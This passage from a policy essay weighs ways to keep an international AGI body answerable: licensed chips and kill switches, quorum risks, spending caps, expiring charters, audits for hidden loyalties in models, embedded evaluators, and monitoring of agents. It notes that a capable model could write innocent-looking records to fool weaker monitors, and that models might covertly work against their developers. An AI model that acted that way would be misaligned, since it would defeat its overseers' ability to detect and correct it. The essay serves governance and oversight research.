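The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old licence. Someone trying to break the lock would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Even 10,000 blocks would take up only about half a per cent of an Nvidia H100 chip. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a broken connection would not stop the computers at once. Couriers could also carry the licences on storage devices.

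*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also describes chips that keep working at reduced capacity when their licences expire, instead of stopping completely. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) presents licensing as a "pause button" that governments or international bodies could use on chips already in service, and warns that people might forge licences.

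The secret keys would need strong protection, because a thief could issue unlimited licences, and if somebody destroyed every copy, the chips would never run again. Petrie recommends keeping backups in different places and requiring several independent parties to cooperate before anyone can use a key. A threshold scheme like the one for the model weights could do this.

Onni Aarne and James Petrie apply the idea to rival governments in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. Each bloc of states could disable much of the others' AI computing by refusing to license it. Aarne and Petrie do not expect blocs to do this regularly, but a country that had fallen behind could use the threat to make the leading countries slow down or share their technology. In another version, governments would jointly sign the rules built into the chips, and each set of rules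 would expire after a period such as three months. No government could then abandon the rules overnight, because it could not rewrite them alone.

Belfield suggests a narrower use, in which the chips for a training run work only after all parties have approved the run. A refusal would stop the next model but leave existing services running.

### What anyone has built

Governments can already cut the power to a building, but chip-level controls are much less advanced. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026) rated 20 ways of controlling AI hardware and concluded that off-switches inside chips still needed research and development. It called shared cryptographic control over training runs "speculative", with no prototype. Finke also plans for a treaty whose signatories cannot halt one another's AI development.

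Ansari cites an estimate that chips with built-in controls would take leading firms 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become common enough. If the work started at the end of 2026, it would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. An AI body could move faster than the rest of the world by installing the new chips in its own data centres first.

A software update might add licences to existing chips sooner. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this would take one to three years, but think it very unlikely to withstand a state unless inspectors could also install cameras or other means of detecting tampering. Petrie's stronger design is mainly meant to defeat a secret private project with about a billion dollars, and he treats stopping a government that has the chips as a more ambitious goal. A host state that seized a data centre would be in that position.

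There are partial precedents, though neither of the following gave several governments keys to the same hardware. Ansari notes that Intel has sold processors with features that customers pay to unlock, and the Future of Life Institute's 2023 demonstration let a model's owner switch it off on someone else's machine. Chip makers may also resist adding such switches. When China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia in 2025 about possible backdoors in its H20 chips, the company answered that its chips had no kill switches and should not have any.

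As with secure hardware, the other founders would have to trust chips that American companies designed. Aarne and Petrie suggest that governments design the locks together, or that two rival blocs each supply a security processor, with the chip locking if the two processors disagree. Inspectors would also examine one finished chip in every thousand in detail. If somebody had slipped in 1,000 doctored chips, the inspectors would have a 63 per cent chance of examining at least one.

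### One founder or several

MacAskill's summary could mean that any founder may use the kill switches alone or that several must agree. Suppose each of the nine founders has a 1 per cent chance each year of using a switch wrongly, because of bad intelligence, a stolen password or a reckless leader. If any founder can act alone and their mistakes are independent, somebody wrongly stops the computers in 8.6 per cent of years:

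1 − 0.99⁹ = 0.086

Over ten years, the chance of at least one wrongful stop is about 60 per cent. Requiring a minimum number of founders to act together (a quorum) reduces this risk but also makes it harder to stop the body when they should. In the table, "rightful stop" refers to a case where the leadership has escaped control and each founder is independently 50 per cent likely to act.

| Founders needed to stop the computers | Wrongful stop in a year, founders independent | Wrongful stop in a year, five founders always act together | Rightful stop | Refusals needed to prevent a stop |
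|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.6% | 4.9% | 99.8% | 9 |
| 2 | 0.34% | 1.1% | 98.0% | 8 |
| 3 | 0.008% | 1.0% | 91.0% | 7 |
| 5 | Under 0.001% | 1.0% | 50.0% | 5 |
| 6 | Under 0.001% | 0.04% | 25.4% | 4 |

A quorum of two or three removes most of the risk from a single reckless founder, and the leadership would need at least seven friendly governments to protect it. With a quorum of six, the majority MacAskill wants for unlocking the weights, four would be enough. The five founders that share intelligence might all make the same mistake, in which case no quorum below six brings the risk under 1 per cent a year.

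With licences, enough founders must sign to keep the chips running, rather than to stop them. Monthly renewal of the decryption key would work the same way. If three of the nine founders' signatures are enough to renew a licence, seven founders must refuse before the chips stop. If all nine must sign, any one founder can stop the chips by doing nothing.

The founders could also set a lower quorum for a short pause than for a long one. Suppose any founder could stop training for three days but needed four others to extend the pause. The body would then lose an average of about six hours of training a year to wrongful pauses. The rule would need a limit on how often one founder could use it, or a hostile government could pause training every week.

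### Blackmail and essential services

A founder that could stop the body's computers on its own might threaten to do so to get a larger share of the profits or a trade concession from another member. Like a threat to block the service, this would be more credible if the founder had another supplier. Ansari thinks the main objection to remote shutdown is political, because many states would not accept that much leverage in one place.

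Aarne and Petrie describe a worse case. A government that had secretly learned to bypass the locks on its own chips could refuse to renew the licences, disabling everybody else's chips while its own kept running. They propose letting a smaller number of governments extend the existing rules when the full group cannot agree on new ones.

This remedy also has a weakness. If an extension needed only one signature, a government could publicly agree to stricter rules but secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres. If an extension needed signatures from two of three blocs, any two could coerce the third. Chips that reported which rules they were running would make secret extensions easier to detect, though a government could claim that some of its chips had gone missing.

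If the body's leaders expected a dispute with its members, they could run services for the members' hospitals and tax offices in every data centre they wanted to protect, so that a shutdown would hurt the members too. Scher and Thiergart advise keeping important non-AI computing out of AI data centres so that a shutdown does less damage. This would not be enough for an AI body, because its members would rely on the AI itself.

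Aarne and Petrie propose that if the licences expired, the chips used for research would stop, while those used for public services would fall back on basic rules that still let them run approved models. Aarne and Petrie expect these rules to be very difficult to build into early versions. A simpler option would be to put the two kinds of work in separate buildings with separate power supplies. The members could then stop the body's research for months without closing hospitals, and would need to stop its public services only if the leadership began misusing the models it already had.

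### Spreading the sites among nations

Dispersing the computers among host states needs no new technology, since each host can already cut off the sites on its own territory. American officials worked out the argument for dispersal in 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, headed a committee on the international control of atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency, chaired the committee's expert advisers, who included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer.

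The Acheson–Lilienthal report argued that inspectors could not reliably police national atomic programmes. It proposed that an international authority control the world's uranium and run the dangerous plants itself. In case a country seized the plants on its territory, the authority would spread its plants and stockpiles among nations so that the others would still have comparable ones. A seizure would be an unmistakable warning, and the country responsible would still need time to turn its plants into a supply of bombs.

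Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a revised version to the United Nations that June. He added punishments for violators that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. Under his plan, the United States would give up its bombs only after the system of control was working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs first, and would not give up its veto. It also distrusted an authority in which the United States and its friends would have a majority.

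The UN's atomic energy commission endorsed the American approach in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not work without Soviet agreement, and Stalin, who had already ordered a rapid bomb programme, might have rejected any version. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

The plan therefore failed over the veto, the order of the steps and a lack of trust, and nobody tested dispersal. MacAskill's plan could meet the same objection about order, because it asks countries such as China to stop frontier training while a US-led project continues.

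### When one country hosts half

The 1946 argument works only if a seizure leaves the other countries with something comparable. If the United States took the body's American sites, the other eight founders would have half of the body's compute, but they would have to pool it to match the United States. If they divided it equally, each would have a sixteenth of the total, an eighth as much as the United States.

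The United States would also have all the compute on its territory that the body did not own. It hosted about 75 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer performance in March 2025, according to the estimate given earlier. Suppose the body owns 10 units of compute and everyone else owns 40, with 75 per cent of those 40 in the United States. After a seizure, the United States would have 35 units (5 seized from the body and 30 others on its territory) and the rest of the world 15, some of it in countries outside the project.

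Seizing a data centre might also give less warning than seizing an atomic plant. A country that took a plutonium plant would still have to make bombs, whereas one that took a data centre with a decrypted model in its memory might be able to use the model the same day.

Hosting half the compute would also give the United States most of the power to stop the body. Suppose the body needs a third of its computers to keep operating. If each founder hosted a ninth of its computers, any seven founders could stop the body by cutting off their sites. Under MacAskill's division, the United States could stop it with any three others. The other eight founders together could not stop it without the United States, because half of the body's computers would still be running.

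An equal division would be closer to what Acheson's advisers had in mind, but the United States would be less likely to join. Forethought also notes that electricity is generally cheaper there than in the other likely founding countries. Training one model across distant sites is also difficult. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights over ordinary internet connections between continents, but the largest public models have over a hundred times as many. The body might therefore need to do each training run at one very large site in a single country.

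Spreading the computers equally among member states would also make the body's leaders harder to control, since they could move work from a hostile host state to friendlier ones.

Licensed chips could correct some of the imbalance from hosting half the compute in one country. If the renewal rules allowed it, the other founders could let the licences for the American sites expire while renewing those for their own. The locks would have to hold against a government that possesses the chips and has jurisdiction over the companies that designed them.

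## Rules that keep the body answerable

Most of the locks that could let members stop an AI body's computers do not exist yet, so the members of a body founded in the next few years would rely mainly on written rules. The test for each rule is whether it would still bind a body that no longer needed anything its members could withhold. A rule might do so if a bank, a court, a host state or someone else outside the leadership's control applied it, or if the AI systems refused to break it.

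### Spending caps and returned profits

MacAskill's draft treaty for Forethought shares out the profits but doesn't limit what the body may spend. A spending cap would set a yearly maximum however much the body earned, and the rest would go back to the members. The European Union has a similar limit on its income. In an ordinary year it may not collect more than 1.4 per cent of its members' combined national income, and every member state has to approve any increase in the limit.

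In the earlier example of strong sales, the body spent $90 billion and had $20 billion left. Under a $90 billion spending cap, that $20 billion would go to the members and the body's plans would not change. If the next model cost $40 billion more, the body would need to spend $130 billion and would have to ask the board to raise the cap, even if sales had grown enough to cover it. Members would regain some control over the budget without contributing to it.

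Member states would have to revise the cap often. If the price of computing halved every two years, $90 billion would buy four times as much computing after four years. Returning every unspent dollar could also leave the body with no reserves. The UN has to credit unspent money to its members, and Guterres complained in January 2026 that this applied even to dues they had never paid.

Leaders who no longer feared the board could ignore the cap as long as banks kept making their payments. Members could prevent this by having customers pay into an account that the leaders did not control, from which a bank released money up to the cap. The cap would then bind even a very rich body, unless its leaders persuaded customers to pay the body directly.

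### A charter that expires

Members would have to replace MacAskill's interim treaty within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever came sooner. The five years would start when AI could do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people at any level of skill. The body could have extremely powerful AI for years before that point. If it were unclear whether AI had met this threshold, an expert committee would decide, but the draft does not specify who would appoint the committee.

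The draft also has no clause ending the body's powers if members miss the deadline. Without one, a member that liked the interim terms could drag out the talks. Intelsat's interim agreements lasted nine years.

Some charters do expire. The treaty that created the European Coal and Steel Community ran for 50 years and ended in 2002. The US Congress let the Export-Import Bank's charter lapse for five months from July 2015, during which the bank managed its old loans but could not approve new ones. An AI body's treaty could work like the bank's charter, so that after it expired the body could keep running existing services for hospitals but could not train new models.

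An expiry clause gives more bargaining power to whichever member would do best without the treaty. If the data centres went back to their host countries when the charter expired, the United States would keep half the body's computers, so it could threaten to let the charter lapse unless the others accepted its terms. If every member had to agree to renewal, any one of them could end the body, much as Russia's veto ended the UN panel on North Korean sanctions.

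The expiry of its founding agreement would hurt even a body that needed nothing from its members, because it would lose its immunities and its clear right to sign contracts. But members would probably renew the agreement on almost any terms once leaving had become very difficult. A first expiry after three or four years, before they had come to rely on the service, might therefore be more useful than one in 2045.

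### Posts that people must fill

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends that different human teams control different stages of AI development, even once AI can do all of the work, and that several people review all the code used to build a model. A treaty could go further and list jobs that only people may hold, such as approving training runs or keeping the encryption keys.

Suppose a director-general needed everyone on a team to help plant a hidden loyalty in an AI model, and each person independently had a 30 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that at least one would refuse is 51 per cent in a team of two, 83 per cent in a team of five and 97 per cent in a team of ten. But a director-general who picked the team could choose people who would not refuse, so the board would have to hire and dismiss the team members itself.

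The leadership could also leave the posts empty. The treaty could forbid training while a key post was vacant, but a member could then halt the body's training by blocking appointments. The United States blocked appointments to the World Trade Organization's appeals court, which by December 2019 had too few judges to hear new cases.

If the body no longer needed its member states, a staffing rule would constrain it only where its AI systems could not act without a person's approval. Even then, a person who approved hundreds of AI decisions a day without being able to check them would do little to limit what the body did.

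### Whom the AI serves

A rule about the AI's own conduct could work without anyone withholding money or other support from the body, because a model that refuses an order will refuse it however rich the leadership is. MacAskill's draft would prevent the AI from being loyal to any single country or person. That rules out loyalty to the director-general, but it does not clearly rule out loyalty to five senior managers acting together or to a bloc of allied states.

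*AI-Enabled Coups* suggests that companies' AI systems should not help executives do anything that would undermine oversight by the board or the shareholders. Under this rule, an AI worker would refuse to hide a training run from the board even if no law forbade it. The rule would suit an international body better than a company.

Somebody must still decide the unclear cases, and Forethought sees a danger in each way of doing so. If the AI followed the intentions of the rule's writers, they could have aims that nobody else could find in the text. If it deferred completely to a committee, the committee could seize power through its interpretations of the rule. If it judged for itself, it might accept a loophole. Forethought recommends searching for difficult cases in advance, with a great deal of effort and computing. Many governments would produce more such cases than one. For example, two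 members' laws might conflict, or two halves of a divided board might each claim to speak for the whole.

Publishing the rule lets outsiders see what the AI is supposed to do, but only an audit can show whether a model has a hidden loyalty. Auditors would need the model's internal workings, its training data, the training code and the record of changes to that code. Developers could also take a digital fingerprint of the finished weights, a short number that changes if anybody alters them. Every member could hold a copy of the fingerprint and use it later to check that the model in use was the one the auditors had examined.

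This protects members for only one generation of models, because leaders who controlled training could leave the rule out of the next. The report concedes that a powerful leader might remove many of its safeguards, but argues that removal becomes harder once they are established, well justified and cheap to run.

A monopoly on frontier AI would make audits for hidden loyalties much weaker. The body's staff would understand such loyalties far better than any outsider, and nobody could rely on the body's own AI to audit for them, because it might have the same loyalty. Several projects of similar ability could check one another.

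### From one government to many

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposes controls for a project run by the US government. An act of Congress would give her safety board binding authority. The project would need approval from a supermajority of the board to train a model, refine it, let its own staff use it, or give it any more access or computing power.

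At each checkpoint the technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next step is safe. If the team could not make the case, the work would stop. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks complete safety cases for very advanced models may not be possible in time, so she expects pauses.

One internal team would audit the project's safety practices, and another would estimate the probability of a catastrophe at each checkpoint. Any technician could halt a training run, much as any worker in Toyota's factories can pull a cord that stops the production line. The technician would then have to justify the halt to both teams within the hour, and serious cases would reach the board a few hours later.

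These controls rely on a government that stands above the project, which an international body would not have.

| Control | US project | Body with many member governments |
|---|---|---|
| Board's authority | Act of Congress | Treaty, which national courts usually cannot enforce against the body |
| Choice of board members | President nominates and Senate confirms, perhaps with a limit on seats for one party | Members choose, perhaps with a limit on seats for one bloc |
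| Auditors' powers | An inspector general can demand records by law | The treaty must grant access, and auditors may report to their own governments |
| Halt ordered from the top | The President alone | Members must agree on who can order it |
| Protection for staff who object | Federal whistleblower laws, which may need amending | An international tribunal, which may rule after the damage is done |

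The American version would mostly pass the test, because police and courts could enforce the law against the project even if it needed no public money. The international version would depend on host states for that enforcement. Hastings-Woodhouse sets aside the risk that the project itself would concentrate power, which is the main concern with an international body. She would also cut the data centres off from outside networks to prevent theft, which would rule out the remote kill switches in MacAskill's plan.

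### Evaluators inside the laboratory

Two companies have begun something close to a trial of outside oversight. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed independent evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave the reason in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Tests of a finished model could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

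Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access and would publish its results. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company. But METR's November assessment of Anthropic, described earlier, was published with the majority of its most informative evidence redacted.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and describes work by four organisations. Apollo Research has six people inside the company for four months to find out whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect this. METR is examining the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. Transluce has six weeks on site to review OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour. Goodfire is studying the models' internal workings,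 mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

The assessors' access is narrower than Altman's promise of "employee-like access" suggested. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports critics' objections that the assessors cannot read OpenAI's internal messages and that Apollo's team must involve the company before any substantive talk with employees not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

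The terms on which Apollo may publish are better than critics might expect, but still restrictive. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's account of them. OpenAI may ask for confidential material to be removed, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose that it declined. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but thinks it falls short of the September pledge.

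Evaluators may also depend on the companies they examine. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, its first named embedded evaluator, and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has opposed such commercial ties in an open letter. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for mishandling sensitive information, but two of them believe the real reason was how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

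These arrangements currently fail the test, because the companies entered them voluntarily and the evaluators cannot stop anything. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions. A treaty could do better by guaranteeing the evaluators' access, paying them from an account the leadership did not control and letting an arbitrator settle disputes over redactions. It could also forbid members to renew the licences for the body's chips until the evaluators had reported. If no report came, the computers would stop when the licences expired, whether or not the leadership cared about its reputation.

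### Watching thousands of agents

Anthropic reported that about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on one platform in August. At that rate, a body would accumulate about 2.7 million agent-days of work between quarterly board meetings (30,000 × 91). Its monitoring system would flag 1.3 million records in those 13 weeks, and about 650 cases would reach a person. A board that met for two days could examine a few dozen of those cases.

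Hastings-Woodhouse would require reports every quarter, and also whenever a model shows a capability on an agreed list or effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) rises by a set amount. The safety frameworks she reviewed in 2025 required new tests after a twofold rise at OpenAI, a fourfold rise at Anthropic and a sixfold rise at Google DeepMind.

If effective compute grew tenfold in a year, these triggers would come about every 3.6, 7.2 and 9.3 months, so a quarterly report would arrive before any of them. If it grew a hundredfold, the twofold trigger would come every 1.8 months, and a board that met quarterly could miss a whole generation of models.

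Members could instead keep delegates at the laboratory permanently. The UN Charter requires each member of the Security Council to have a representative at the UN's seat at all times, for similar reasons. But delegates usually wait for instructions from their capitals, which could arrive too late, so members would have to let the delegates order a short pause on their own authority.

Members might run their own AI models over the agents' records and have them report anything odd, at little cost. These models could read far more of the records than the delegates could. But members who had given up frontier training would be using weaker models than the one they were watching, and a capable model trying to hide something might write records that looked innocent to a weaker one.

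Weaker models could still check facts that are hard to fake, such as whether electricity use matches the approved training runs or whether hours are missing from the records. They would need data from meters and chips that the leadership did not control. The members could also use one of the body's older models, provided that nobody had planted a loyalty in it too. The members could monitor the body this way even if it no longer needed them, but their ability to act on the findings depends on that need.

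### Doing without a single body

*AI-Enabled Coups* advises governments not to centralise AI development unless doing so is necessary to reduce other risks. Several competing projects could check one another's models, and none could easily defy its customers, because they would buy elsewhere. Such competition would keep the body answerable better than any treaty clause.

The objection to competition is that competitors race. MacAskill wants a monopoly mainly so that the developer can slow down at dangerous moments, and he thinks even a few months' pause could be hugely valuable. A company with a rival close behind might not dare to pause. Competition also protects other countries less if all the competitors answer to the US government.

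Forethought suggests a compromise in which one project trains the models and several organisations sell access to them. Customers could then change suppliers, but any hidden loyalty in the models would be present whichever supplier they chose.

Member states could also keep capable models of their own, which would give them substitutes for the body's models and better tools for auditing it. Few could afford this alone, and each additional laboratory would be another target for theft and perhaps another competitor in the race. A group of smaller members might run one joint laboratory that deliberately stayed several months behind the body. It would be useful as long as the body's lead did not grow too fast.

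Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes a model without a treaty organisation. One or more ordinary companies would develop AGI under government safety rules, and people, funds and governments worldwide could buy shares. The host government would promise not to nationalise the company, and each country's stake might be capped at, say, 20 per cent.

Bostrom argues that property law is better tested than a new treaty and quicker to use. He also thinks an international laboratory would struggle to keep secrets because its staff would come from many countries and might have diplomatic protection. He roughly estimates that worldwide share ownership would have a Gini coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92, where 0 is perfect equality and 1 means one person owns everything. A project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would score 0.96.

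Votes could be much more concentrated than profits, however. Bostrom describes three classes of share, carrying 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. If a company issued 900 million, 99 million and 1 million of them respectively, holders of the last class would own 0.1 per cent of the shares and have about 35 per cent of the votes. Bostrom suggests that this class might go to key parties such as founders, who could then be harder to remove than a director-general.

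A company would at least lack a treaty body's immunity, so its host's law would still bind it however rich it became. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026, for example, the state's attorney general cited 80 incidents that he said showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

Other governments would have less power. They could buy shares, regulate what the company sold in their markets and, as a last resort, seize any data centres on their territory. Bostrom accepts that rival states would probably still build their own AI, because the United States might restrict what the company could sell abroad. Foreign governments experienced this in June 2026, when Washington cut off access to Anthropic's newest models. It isn't clear that owning shares would have preserved their access.
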